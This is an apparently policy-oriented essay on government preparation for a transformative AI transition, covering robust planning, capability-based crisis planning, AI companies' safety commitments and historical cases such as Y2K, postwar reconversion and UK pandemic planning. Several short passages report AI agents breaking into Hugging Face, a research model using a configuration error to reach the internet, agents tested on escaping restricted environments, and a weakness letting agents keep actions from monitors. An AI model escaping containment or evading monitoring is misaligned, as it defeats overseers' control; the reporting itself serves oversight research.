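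However, if change is slow, the fund costs £2 billion more than doing nothing new, and critics will call it a waste. If the chance of steady change is 15 per cent, keeping existing benefits is cheaper on average as long as the chance of sudden change is below about 9 per cent. A government with good evidence that the chance of sudden change is 2 per cent should therefore keep existing benefits. The fund makes sense for a government whose advisers put that chance anywhere from 2 to 20 per cent and cannot narrow the range.

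Robust plans can also be too cautious. Lempert and colleagues accept that an entrepreneur, or a leader who believes the nation has been wronged, may care most about the few futures that offer huge gains. For the same reason, a country far behind in AI might reject a cautious plan that seems obvious to its richer rivals. Robustness suits people with a lot to lose, probably including most citizens in a transformative transition, but those people do not always make the decision.

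### Who chooses the futures

The results depend heavily on which futures planners include. Suppose an adviser adds a fourth future, in which employers dismiss few people but almost stop hiring. Many young people give up looking for work, so the unemployment rate barely moves and the fund does not grow. In this future, the fund costs £26 billion, while large-scale retraining still costs £12 billion. The fund's largest regret therefore rises to £14 billion, and retraining becomes the robust plan.

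Tracking hiring as well as job losses could fix the fund's weakness in the new future. If this added £1 billion to the fund's cost in the first three futures and cut its cost in the fourth to £17 billion, its largest regret would be £5 billion, and it would again be the robust choice.

But an adviser who had wanted retraining all along could have invented the fourth future to get it. Lempert and colleagues take the rule of choosing the plan with the smallest maximum regret from the statistician Leonard Savage, and they acknowledge that people can manipulate it by misreporting their beliefs. The rule also gives a view the same weight however few people hold it, and it can give too much weight to very unlikely disasters. Lempert and colleagues prefer to search many futures with the people affected and show them where each plan fails, so that those people can decide openly which failures to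 accept.

They would still rather include too many futures than too few, because people can remove an implausible one later but cannot test a plan against one that nobody thought of. This works only if somebody removes the implausible ones. In the mid-2000s, the US government based a national list of emergency capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues point out that this skewed the list towards terrorism, and that the scenarios continued to shape it long after the threats had changed.

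A government can use a plan that promises to adapt as an excuse for leaving a hard choice to the next government. Signposts make such delay harder if they come with a date. A promise to "review the fund if hiring falls" sets no date and makes nobody responsible. Delay is more embarrassing for a minister who has promised to publish hiring figures every quarter and answer for them in parliament.

### What a government needs to be able to do

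Capability-based planning starts from what a government might have to do in a crisis. Armed forces and emergency services have long used it. Mengesha and colleagues, most of them from a taskforce run by Arcadia Impact, applied it to AI in August 2026.

The researchers chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats, and AI-enabled cyber threats. They described each kind with three either-or questions so that they wouldn't simply collect the scenarios that worried them most. For cyber threats, they asked whether somebody intended the harm, whether a few actors or many had access to the AI, and whether the AI acted alone or needed human approval. Three questions give eight combinations, and the researchers looked for a scenario to fit each. One scenario might be a company's AI agents accidentally shutting down a power grid without anyone's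 approval.

Each capability combines a function with a target. For example, "cut off" and "deployment" together describe the ability to stop people from using a model already in service. The researchers listed 65 such capabilities. A complete assessment would test each one against all 28 scenarios, for a total of 1,820 capability-scenario pairs.

For each pair, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions:

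- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

If a scenario creates no need for a capability, the rater leaves the rest blank. Otherwise, the rater also scores the capability's effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. A government can then choose a rule that reflects its aims and count the scenarios in which each capability satisfies that rule.

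| Rule | The capability counts in a scenario if it... |
|---|---|
| No regret | is needed, helps at least partly and has no severe side effects |
| Decisive only | changes the course of the crisis and has no severe side effects |
| Do no harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst case | meets the load-bearing rule in a scenario that threatens human existence |

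In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule, because almost every crisis needs coordination. The exception was the "decisive only" rule, since coordination rarely ends a crisis. Mobilising institutions satisfied that rule in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while cutting off deployed AI satisfied it in 32 per cent, more than any other capability.

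Mengesha and colleagues warn against relying on this ranking. They had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did most of the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of experts. They suggest that if the rules still agreed in a full study, governments could act before settling how much risk to accept. However, some of the agreement comes from how they defined the rules. Any capability that satisfies "decisive only" or "do no harm" in a scenario also satisfies "no regret", and "worst case" is "load-bearing" applied to fewer scenarios. "Mobilising institutions" is also broad enough to fit almost any emergency.

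Another result is more worrying if it holds up. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each had an independent 95 per cent chance of working, all 12 would work only 54 per cent of the time. The gap between what a scenario required and what a government could improvise in time was also wider for loss of control (62 per cent) than for concentration of power (57 per cent), biological threats (38 per cent) or cyber threats (36 per cent). Governments already have public health agencies and cyber defence teams, but hardly any have an office for stopping a runaway AI system.

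In one scenario, where somebody wins a race to build AGI, no capability was indispensable. Mengesha and colleagues say this could mean that their list of capabilities has a gap or that emergency response cannot solve the problem. The second explanation seems plausible, because once somebody has won, it may be too late to bargain or set limits.

Their most practical advice is to name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and to check which contacts with AI companies and allied governments would work in an emergency. Both steps take few resources, but Hurricane Katrina showed that naming a lead department is not enough if nobody checks that it has done the work.

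Choosing scenarios by fixed questions makes the researchers' choices visible, but not neutral. When several scenarios fitted the same combination of answers, the researchers favoured the more severe one. Because every scenario has equal weight, the rankings also depend on the mix of scenarios in the collection. None of the four kinds of crisis is mass unemployment, so a fund for displaced workers could hardly rank highly, however likely people were to need it. Governments can use the method to work out which capabilities they should have, but not when to fund or use them.

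### Payments that start on a trigger

Unemployment is a good candidate for a trigger because governments already measure it. In RAND's report on its economic games, Shenk and colleagues propose triggered emergency payments and recommend monitoring the labour market in real time.

The United States has had a modest version since 1970. Its Extended Benefits programme pays extra weeks of unemployment insurance in states where unemployment passes a set level, a trigger meant to avoid the delay of passing new legislation. In 1981 Congress raised that level to save money. Few states qualified during the recession of 1990–91, so Congress had to pass a temporary programme, which became law in November 1991, eight months after the recession ended.

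A trigger can also be too sensitive. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed automatic payments to households whenever the three-month average unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its lowest point in the previous year. The rate had crossed that threshold early in every American recession since 1970. It did so again in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed. Part of the rise came from people entering the labour market rather than losing jobs.

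Neither trigger would have detected the harm that AI may already be doing. The gap in young workers' employment in the jobs most exposed to AI appeared without any widespread displacement. A trigger based on hiring in those jobs might detect such a change, but it could also go off in an ordinary technology industry slump. Two thresholds could limit the cost of mistakes. Crossing the lower one would require the government to hire staff, check who was affected and prepare to pay, but payments would start only at the higher one. This preparation would let payments start months sooner if they were needed, and would cost little if the alarm were false.

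Triggers that release money are fairly safe, since the likely abuses are overpayment and manipulated statistics. Standing powers to close data centres, seize equipment or cut off communications are far more dangerous. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can declare an emergency alone, but Congress can end it only with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 has lasted more than 45 years.

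Capability-based planning could easily miss this danger. Mengesha and colleagues assume a "good-faith government" when they decide at what point in a scenario a government would use a capability. Their side-effect scores therefore mainly measure the harm such a government would do by using a power properly, and reflect little of what a would-be autocrat could do with it. Concentration of power is one of their four kinds of crisis, and some capabilities that would help against a runaway AI system could also help someone concentrate power.

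Legislators can reduce the risk that a power will be abused by making it narrow and brief. For example, a law might let an official disconnect a specified data centre for 72 hours, require a different body to confirm that the threshold for doing so had been crossed, and end the power unless the legislature voted to extend it. These limits would not stop a government that ignored the law, but they would make abuse easier to recognise and easier for officials to refuse. A power written during a crisis would probably be broader.

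### Promises by AI companies

AI companies began making if-then commitments in 2023. A government with such a commitment would need to know, for instance, what must happen if tests show that AI can help someone make a biological weapon, but not when AI will be able to do so.

Anthropic published the first company-wide policy of this kind in September 2023. It linked dangerous capabilities to increasingly strict safeguards. Under its original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the company would have to pause training temporarily if its progress outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

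Part of the policy worked. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons. In its own review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says the commitment led staff to develop better filters for dangerous content. But the company could not tell whether its models had crossed the threshold. The models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

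The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company also narrowed the matching security standard on 14 May 2025, the same month the stricter safeguards took effect. The standard no longer required protecting models against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. That may well be right, but Anthropic was changing a standard that it had to meet itself.

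In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause pledge. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. An executive quoted by Semafor saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had already weakened the pledge. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but the second version also allowed it if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

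Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They point out that a company that must pause after declaring a threshold crossed has a strong reason not to declare it. They think it is better to admit that a promise is unrealistic than to keep it on paper, and they welcome the regular risk reports that Anthropic now publishes. They still worry, among other things, that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the reports, and that Anthropic largely assesses its own work.

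The new policy does promise to delay development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It would then wait until its own safeguards were as good. Neither promise covers a close race between several companies when one is careless, which is probably the most dangerous case and the one most like the present. The second promise is also fragile because it depends on evidence from every such competitor. If there were five, and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of providing the evidence, all five would do so only about a third of the time.

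The policy's threshold for automated research shows how hard such thresholds are to apply. The February version set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. METR later estimated the speed-up at Anthropic, but it used a different baseline and did not isolate the models' contribution, so the estimate does not show whether Anthropic crossed the threshold. Even this careful outside study, with access to internal data, produced a range that runs from below a twofold speed-up to above it. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

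### OpenAI's critical model

OpenAI's thresholds had a clearer effect. Its Preparedness Framework rates dangerous capabilities, with "Critical" as the highest level. OpenAI defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Earlier models had reached "High", the level below.

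On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for its coming model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. By acting before it was certain, OpenAI avoided some of the trouble Anthropic had with ambiguous tests. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first for any model. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later.

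OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run stayed on hold. How much of this the threshold caused is unclear. OpenAI attributed the pause to several developments, including the possible Critical rating and rapid progress in its research. Its agents had also broken into the AI company Hugging Face a month earlier, although Astra was not involved. Given the pressure it was under, OpenAI might have paused even without a framework.

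OpenAI next paused in response to an incident rather than a capability rating. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. Anthropic likewise delayed its next model after it had already given up its pledge to pause.

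These cases suggest that companies kept to their thresholds when compliance took weeks of work or an affordable amount of money. Anthropic built the safeguards it had promised, and OpenAI slowed a valuable model. The one commitment that could have required an open-ended stop was gone before anyone could enforce it. Companies also proved able to pause without a pledge, but a company that does so can resume whenever it chooses, and competitors cannot know in advance how long it will wait.

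Competition would matter less if all developers faced the same thresholds and an outside body enforced them. Mengesha and colleagues note that companies' published thresholds differ considerably and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. California has required developers to report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York will from January 2027, but these reports are of little use unless officials can investigate them and order companies to act.

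Outside checks have begun on a small scale. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year had found several weaknesses. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

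## Has preparation reduced harm?

If outside reviewers confirm that OpenAI has fixed its monitoring, and no agent escapes for a year, the fixes may have prevented an escape, or there may have been none to prevent. This attribution problem applies to all preparation, because measuring its benefit requires comparing the harm that happened with the harm that would have happened without it, which nobody can observe.

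Successful preparation is hard to recognise because the disaster does not happen. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025) observes that the more people believe a warning beforehand, the less credit they give it afterwards. Its example is a critic who listed the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer among failed predictions, although the 1987 agreement to limit CFCs was one reason they did not come true. Bad outcomes are also hard to interpret, because a country that prepares and still suffers badly may have prepared poorly or faced a harder problem than its neighbours.

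*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters reward the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness, even though a dollar of preparedness prevents an estimated $15 of later damage. Politicians therefore have little reason to prepare. According to WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), only 3 per cent of federal disaster spending between 1985 and 2010 went on preparedness. The $15 figure comes from floods, storms and other disasters that happen often enough to study, so it cannot be applied to a danger that has never occurred.

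Some evidence can separate good preparation from good luck. Researchers can compare places that faced the same threat but prepared differently, or study what happened when an event differed from the one a plan was written for. They can also check which powers, stockpiles and contacts people used, as investigators did when they found that rescuers had followed the boat plan from the Hurricane Pam exercise.

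Comparison with an unprepared place is especially useful. Suppose an observer thinks a computer fault has a 50 per cent chance of being serious, and that repairs would prevent visible trouble from a serious fault 95 per cent of the time. If a country makes the repairs and nothing happens, the observer should lower the estimate only to 49 per cent. If a country makes no repairs and nothing happens, and a serious fault would have caused visible trouble there 80 per cent of the time, the observer should lower the estimate from 50 to 17 per cent.

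### The year 2000 problem

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, because storage was expensive and programmers did not expect their work to last until 2000. When the year became 00, a program might read it as 1900 and treat a new credit card as if it had expired decades ago. Many unrelated systems could fail at the same moment.

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts American spending on the problem at about $100 billion. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, gives a worldwide range of $300 billion to $500 billion but warns that the evidence for it is weak. Organisations first had to list their systems, which many had never done, and then test and repair them. Some repairs gave every year four digits. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept two digits and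 made the program read, for example, 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, which only postponed the fault until dates passed the end of that range.

The tests showed that the fault was real. In 1998 the operators of a Swedish nuclear reactor set its computers' clocks to 1 January 2000, and the computers shut the reactor down. When Chrysler ran the same test at a car factory, the security system would not let anyone in or out.

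A related calendar error allows an unusually clean comparison because it affected two aluminium plants that ran the same control software. The software subtracted the number of days already counted from 366, and it could not handle the result of zero on 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year. One plant shut down and its equipment was damaged. Staff at the sister plant in Tasmania heard about the failure in time to switch to manual control, and avoided millions of dollars in losses. The warning clearly prevented harm, but it cost almost nothing, so the case is better evidence for sharing information quickly than for inspecting every machine in advance.

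Hundreds of faults appeared after 1 January 2000, and organisations fixed most of them quickly. One harmful exception was in a system used by nine British hospitals, which miscalculated pregnant women's ages. More than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. Staff discovered the error only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome.

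### Quiggin's case against the repairs

The Australian economist John Quiggin thinks most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) points to countries and firms that did little. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, yet Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did the many small American businesses that were unprepared. Quiggin would have repaired the few systems that had to run without interruption and let everyone else "fix on failure", which means correcting faults after they appear.

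He also argues that this was clear by mid-1999. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35 per cent of failures would occur during 1999, as programs began to handle later dates, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero. But if the true expected number for 1999 had been three, there would still have been a 5 per cent chance of seeing none, and five or six would then have been likely in 2000. That possibility justified some spending at power stations and hospitals.

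Defenders of the repairs reply that Italy was not really unprepared. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts with United Nations support, adjusted each country's spending for the number of automated systems it had. By one such measure, which Thomas quotes, Italy spent $97 per telephone line in 1999 and the United States spent $195.

Late starters also got more for their money. In 1996 repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998, but it fell to a few pennies because programmers developed tools that automated much of the work. By then the early starters had also learned which kinds of equipment were at risk. The Senate committee adds that multinational companies repaired their foreign sites, that many organisations had extra staff ready on the night, and that others set their clocks back.

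If this help meant that a serious fault had only a 30 per cent chance of causing visible trouble in Italy, Italy's uneventful New Year should lower the observer's estimate only from 50 per cent to 41, not to 17. The comparison is therefore weaker than Quiggin suggests. But he reasonably answers that Australia could also have waited and used the American tools. Although somebody had to pay to develop them, not every country had to start early.

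Organisations may also have hidden some failures. Thirty-two countries told the Cooperation Center they had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported some there. Even so, no country could have hidden a national power cut or the collapse of its banks.

The largest error concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and other machines. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of them to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested the rate was 0.001 per cent, at least two thousand times lower. If someone had paid for those tests two years earlier, many organisations could have avoided checking equipment that had no fault.

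Quiggin attributes the overspending on year 2000 repairs to how blame would be assigned. A manager who skipped the repairs could expect a lawsuit if systems failed, but nobody sued managers for spending too much. Healy and Malhotra found the opposite problem in disaster policy, where governments prepare too little because voters do not reward preparation. The difference is probably due to how easily failures can be traced to the person responsible. The year 2000 problem had a fixed date and a simple remedy, so a failure would have pointed to a particular manager, whereas a politician who neglects a levee has usually left office by the time it breaks.

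The Senate committee judged the spending necessary, but neither it nor Quiggin was neutral. The committee had spent two years urging people to act, and Quiggin had publicly predicted a non-event. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin writes in *Y2K* that hardly anyone has changed their mind and that nobody has published a serious evaluation. The evidence best supports the view that repairs to critical systems prevented real failures and that a large but unknown share of the other work was unnecessary.

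### A second test, on 11 September

Some of the work banks did to prepare for the year 2000 was useful in an unforeseen disaster less than two years later, when the attack on the World Trade Center destroyed offices and communications across New York's financial district. *Challenges to the Payments System Following September 11* (Stewart, 2002), by the second-ranking official at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that managers had worked out how to keep each core business running if its systems failed, and that organisations had kept lists of telephone numbers for other firms, regulators and suppliers.

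Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, ran without interruption, and the main stock exchanges reopened after six days with record trading. Stewart said it was fortunate that the year 2000 preparations were so recent.

The plans also had a serious gap, because they assumed that only one firm would be out of action at a time. When many firms moved to their backup sites at once, those sites had to communicate over connections nobody had tested. The GAO, Congress's audit office, noted that stock markets had their longest closure since the 1930s and that firms partly improvised their recovery. Stewart gave other reasons for the recovery, including the banks' sound finances and emergency lending by the Federal Reserve, which had $46 billion in direct loans outstanding on 12 September.

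The contact lists and business plans prepared for Y2K were useful on 11 September 2001 because they did not depend on the cause of the failure, whereas correcting two-digit dates did not help. This supports Quiggin's view that more of the money should have gone to general disaster preparedness, which organisations could have paid for without the Y2K scare.

### Eight million unemployed who never appeared

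When Japan surrendered in August 1945, the United States had about 12 million people in its armed forces, and federal spending was roughly two-fifths of national output. The government's reconversion office warned that unemployment could reach eight million by the following spring, or about one worker in seven. Some economists had been gloomier. In 1943 Paul Samuelson warned that if the country demobilised and removed its economic controls hastily, unemployment would be the worst any economy had ever faced.

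About nine million people left the armed forces in the year to June 1946. Unemployment that year averaged 2.3 million, or just under 4 per cent. Families had saved heavily during the war, when there were few new cars or houses to buy. They now spent the money, so firms that had been making tanks had ready customers.

The low unemployment figure leaves out some losses. Many women left paid work after the war, some by choice and others because employers dismissed them to make room for returning men. Those who stopped looking for a job did not count as unemployed. Millions of workers went on strike in 1946, and consumer prices rose by about 18 per cent during the year.

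Congress had begun preparing well before the end of the war. The GI Bill, which became law in June 1944, offered veterans up to $20 a week for as long as a year while they looked for work. It also paid for education and training and guaranteed loans for homes and businesses. Another 1944 law let the government settle cancelled war contracts quickly, so that manufacturers had the cash to return to civilian production.

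The GI Bill cannot explain most of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. About a million veterans were at college in the autumn of 1946. Even if all of them had been unemployed instead, total unemployment would have been about 3.3 million, less than half the forecast. Settling the contracts may have mattered more, because idle factories would not have hired anyone, but there is no comparable country that cancelled its contracts slowly to test this against.

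The nearest comparison is with the First World War, when American soldiers received $60 and their fare home. The economy recovered at first but entered a severe depression in 1920. The treatment of veterans explains little of the difference between this outcome and the one after the later preparation, because the government had also raised interest rates and cut its spending sharply before the depression.

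Researchers know more about the GI Bill's effect on education. They can't just compare veterans with other men, because the army had rejected many who were in poor health or could barely read. The economist Marcus Stanley instead compared men born in different years. In a 2003 study, he estimated that the GI Bill and its Korean War successor together raised college attainment by 15 to 20 per cent among men born between 1921 and 1933. The gains went mainly to men from better-off families. Sarah Turner and John Bound found that black veterans from the South gained little, partly because segregated colleges had few places for them.

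Preparation based on the wrong forecast still helped here, largely because of its design. The weekly allowance went only to veterans who were out of work, so Congress spent less than a fifth of what it had set aside. Education was useful in a boom as well as a slump. If Congress had built work camps for eight million people, most would have been empty.

The error did some harm, however. Congress cut taxes in November 1945 partly to prevent a slump, when the greater danger was inflation. The tax cut added to the rise in prices, though the end of wartime price controls probably contributed more.

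### Britain's plan for influenza

Before COVID-19, the British government ranked pandemic influenza among the country's most serious risks. In its 2011 strategy, the government assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading. The strategy therefore focused on treating the sick and coping with the deaths, and contained little about mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine.

In October 2016, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal set in the seventh week of a severe influenza pandemic. The exercise showed that Britain's plans and resources would not be enough. Local officials doubted that care homes could take in the patients whom hospitals would need to discharge. In the spring of 2020, hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes in a month, many without a test for the coronavirus.

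The UK's Covid-19 inquiry found in its first report, published in July 2024, that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". By June 2020 the government had completed work on only eight of the 22 lessons from Cygnus, partly because it had moved staff to planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. The inquiry also criticised the confusing overlap between organisations, and found that advisers too rarely questioned the assumptions behind the plan.

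Completing all 22 lessons from Cygnus would have helped with care homes and hospital staffing, but Cygnus was an influenza exercise, and the gaps it exposed were within the existing plan. Alice, an exercise held earlier in 2016, dealt with MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus, and gave reason to doubt that the plan covered the right disease. Participants in Alice raised quarantine and contact tracing, but officials did little about either before 2020.

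Some of the influenza preparation was useful anyway. Emergency legislation that officials had drafted after Cygnus became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in under a week in March 2020. Hospitals used the influenza stockpile of masks and gloves, although it held no gowns. The 2011 assumption about spread was much harder to adapt. Ministers had no ready plan for closing most of the economy, or for deciding when to reopen it.

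The inquiry recommends that ministers test a new strategy in a national exercise at least every three years and bring in outsiders to challenge it. Quiggin proposes a similar safeguard against the opposite mistake, excessive preparation. His official sceptic would be modelled on the Catholic Church's "devil's advocate", who used to argue against candidates for sainthood. Such a sceptic could have asked in 1998 whether lifts depended on the date, or in 2016 what would happen if the next pandemic were not influenza.

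After an outbreak of MERS killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, legal changes made it easier to approve new tests quickly and trace contacts. By the end of 2020, South Korea had recorded about 900 deaths from COVID-19, while the UK, with a population about 30 per cent larger, had recorded more than 70,000. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. But South Koreans also wore masks more readily and remembered the earlier outbreak, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap was due to the legal changes.

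### Did better-prepared countries have fewer deaths?

The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, scores 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. It ranked the United States first and the UK second. Within a year both had very high death tolls from COVID-19, and several early studies found that countries with higher scores had recorded more deaths.

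Differences in age and record-keeping can produce that pattern even if preparation works. Suppose an infection kills 5 per cent of people over 65 and 0.1 per cent of everyone else, and that two countries control it equally well. In the first, 20 per cent of people are over 65, so about 1.1 per cent of infected people die. In the second, 4 per cent are over 65, so about 0.3 per cent of infected people die. If the second country also records only a quarter of its deaths, the first appears to have a death rate nearly 15 times as high. Rich countries tend to have older populations, better records and higher scores on the index.

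In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for both problems by accounting for each country's age structure and using excess deaths, which are deaths from any cause above the normal number. The result reversed, and countries with higher scores had fewer deaths. The United States still did much worse than its score implied.

This finding isn't conclusive either. Some of the researchers had helped to produce the index, and excess deaths in poor countries are estimated from models. A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* also adjusted for age and found no clear link between preparedness scores and infection or death rates. It found lower infection rates in countries where people trusted the government and one another. The two studies used different outcomes and periods, which may explain some of the disagreement. Laboratories and written plans are also easier to measure than whether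 a president will listen to the people who run them.

### Three institutions that look ahead

Some governments have permanent institutions for thinking about the future. These are even harder to evaluate than an emergency plan, because they mainly produce advice, and ministers who follow it may never say where it came from.

Finland's Committee for the Future consists of 17 members of parliament. It began as a temporary committee in 1993, during a severe recession, and became permanent in 2000. The government presents a report on the future once in each four-year parliamentary term, so ministers must deal with long-term questions at least that often. The committee drafts parliament's response, but it seldom handles bills and controls no ministry's budget.

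The political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio found that the committee's members valued the chance to discuss issues with less party conflict, but that the committee had limited influence on policy. The committee does not vote on matters such as taxes, which probably explains both findings.

Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency had a more visible effect in 2020 than the committee did. It opened its stores of masks and other medical equipment in March, when many countries had run short. It could do this because it had money, warehouses and a legal duty to fill them, none of which the committee has.

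Singapore set up its Centre for Strategic Futures in 2009. The centre, now part of the Prime Minister's Office, runs scenario exercises, looks for early signs of change and trains civil servants. It cannot order a ministry to act on its work, but its position gives it access to the officials who can. Most published accounts of the centre come from people who have worked in or with the Singaporean government, so there is little independent evidence of its effect.

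Singapore had prepared carefully for epidemics since the SARS outbreak of 2003, and it kept COVID-19 deaths low in 2020. But the virus spread quickly through crowded dormitories for migrant workers, and by December nearly half of the workers living there had been infected. The government later admitted that it should have been better prepared for outbreaks in the dormitories. Nobody outside the government knows whether its foresight centre missed this danger too, or warned ministries and was ignored.

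The US Office of Technology Assessment, set up under a 1972 law, worked for Congress. Committee leaders could ask it for studies, and a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats supervised it. It published about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. The reports usually described the available options without recommending one, and Congress did not have to act on them.

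Supporters of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which cost about $22 million a year, credited one study of a plan to replace the Social Security Administration's computers with saving $368 million. Critics said that the office duplicated other agencies' work and that its studies, which often took more than a year, arrived too late for votes. A new Republican majority closed it in 1995 while looking for cuts to Congress's own budget. Bruce Bimber, who wrote a history of the office, found that it had survived for two decades by being useful to both parties. Its neutrality did not prevent the closure, because no powerful group stood to lose much from it.

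Decision-makers seem most likely to use advice from these institutions when they have asked for it and have a decision coming up, as with the Social Security study. Even a good general report on the future of work does not meet those conditions. If the institutions wait for requests, however, they will rarely be asked about dangers that ministers have not thought of, which are the ones a foresight body is supposed to find.

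### How far the cases resemble a transformative transition

The table compares the cases on four points that affected how easy they were to prepare for.

| Case | How specific was the threat? | Did people know the date? | Who was responsible for the response? | Could people adapt the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 problem | A known fault in particular systems | Yes, exactly | Each organisation, under pressure from auditors and regulators | Yes, by repairing critical systems first |
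| Return to peace after 1945 | Known tasks, but a wrong forecast of unemployment | Not exactly, but the war would end | Congress and a few federal agencies | Yes, because payments followed need |
| COVID-19 in the UK | A known type of disaster, but the wrong disease | No | Many organisations with overlapping duties | Partly, for laws and supplies but not for strategy |
| Foresight institutions | Usually broad | Usually not | Ministers and legislators, not the institutions | Yes, but only the advice |

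A known date clearly helps. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* quotes the Australian Treasury as observing that firms knew exactly when the problem would arrive and could plan around it. The date also made delay embarrassing, whereas a British official in 2017 could put off the lessons of Cygnus for another year without visible consequences. But knowing the date does not ensure that people study the right danger. Organisations met the deadline for 2000 and still checked millions of harmless chips.

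Clear responsibility seems to matter at least as much, although four cases cannot prove it. A company's directors had to satisfy their auditors about the company's computers. By contrast, the UK inquiry struggled to draw a readable chart of the bodies involved in pandemic planning.

Of these cases, the year 2000 problem is the least like a transformative transition. The repairs were meant to leave society as it was, and engineers could test most of them by changing a computer's clock. The problem's most relevant feature is that many systems could have failed at the same time, as they did on 11 September and might in an attack by AI agents.

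Reconversion involved far more people, and it is the best evidence here that a government can help millions of workers change jobs quickly. But those workers were returning to a familiar kind of economy. Planners already understood car factories and colleges, and veterans could train for occupations that would still exist when they finished. A government retraining people during an intelligence explosion could not be sure that the occupations it chose would last that long.

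The pandemic comes closer to a transformative transition in speed and uncertainty. Officials had to decide on unfamiliar rules within days, and a wrong assumption made years earlier limited their options. But the pandemic left courts, parliaments and most jobs in place, and vaccines let people return to something like their former lives. After a transformative transition, there may be no former state to return to, so a plan to keep services going until normal life resumes could rest on a wrong assumption, as preparing for influenza did.

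Foresight institutions deal with the subjects that most resemble such a transition, but they have the weakest evidence of success. Governments could plan now to collect better evidence on some preparations when the next disruption comes. For example, a ministry that can afford to start a retraining scheme in only ten of twenty similar towns could choose the ten at random and compare them with the others after a wave of job losses.
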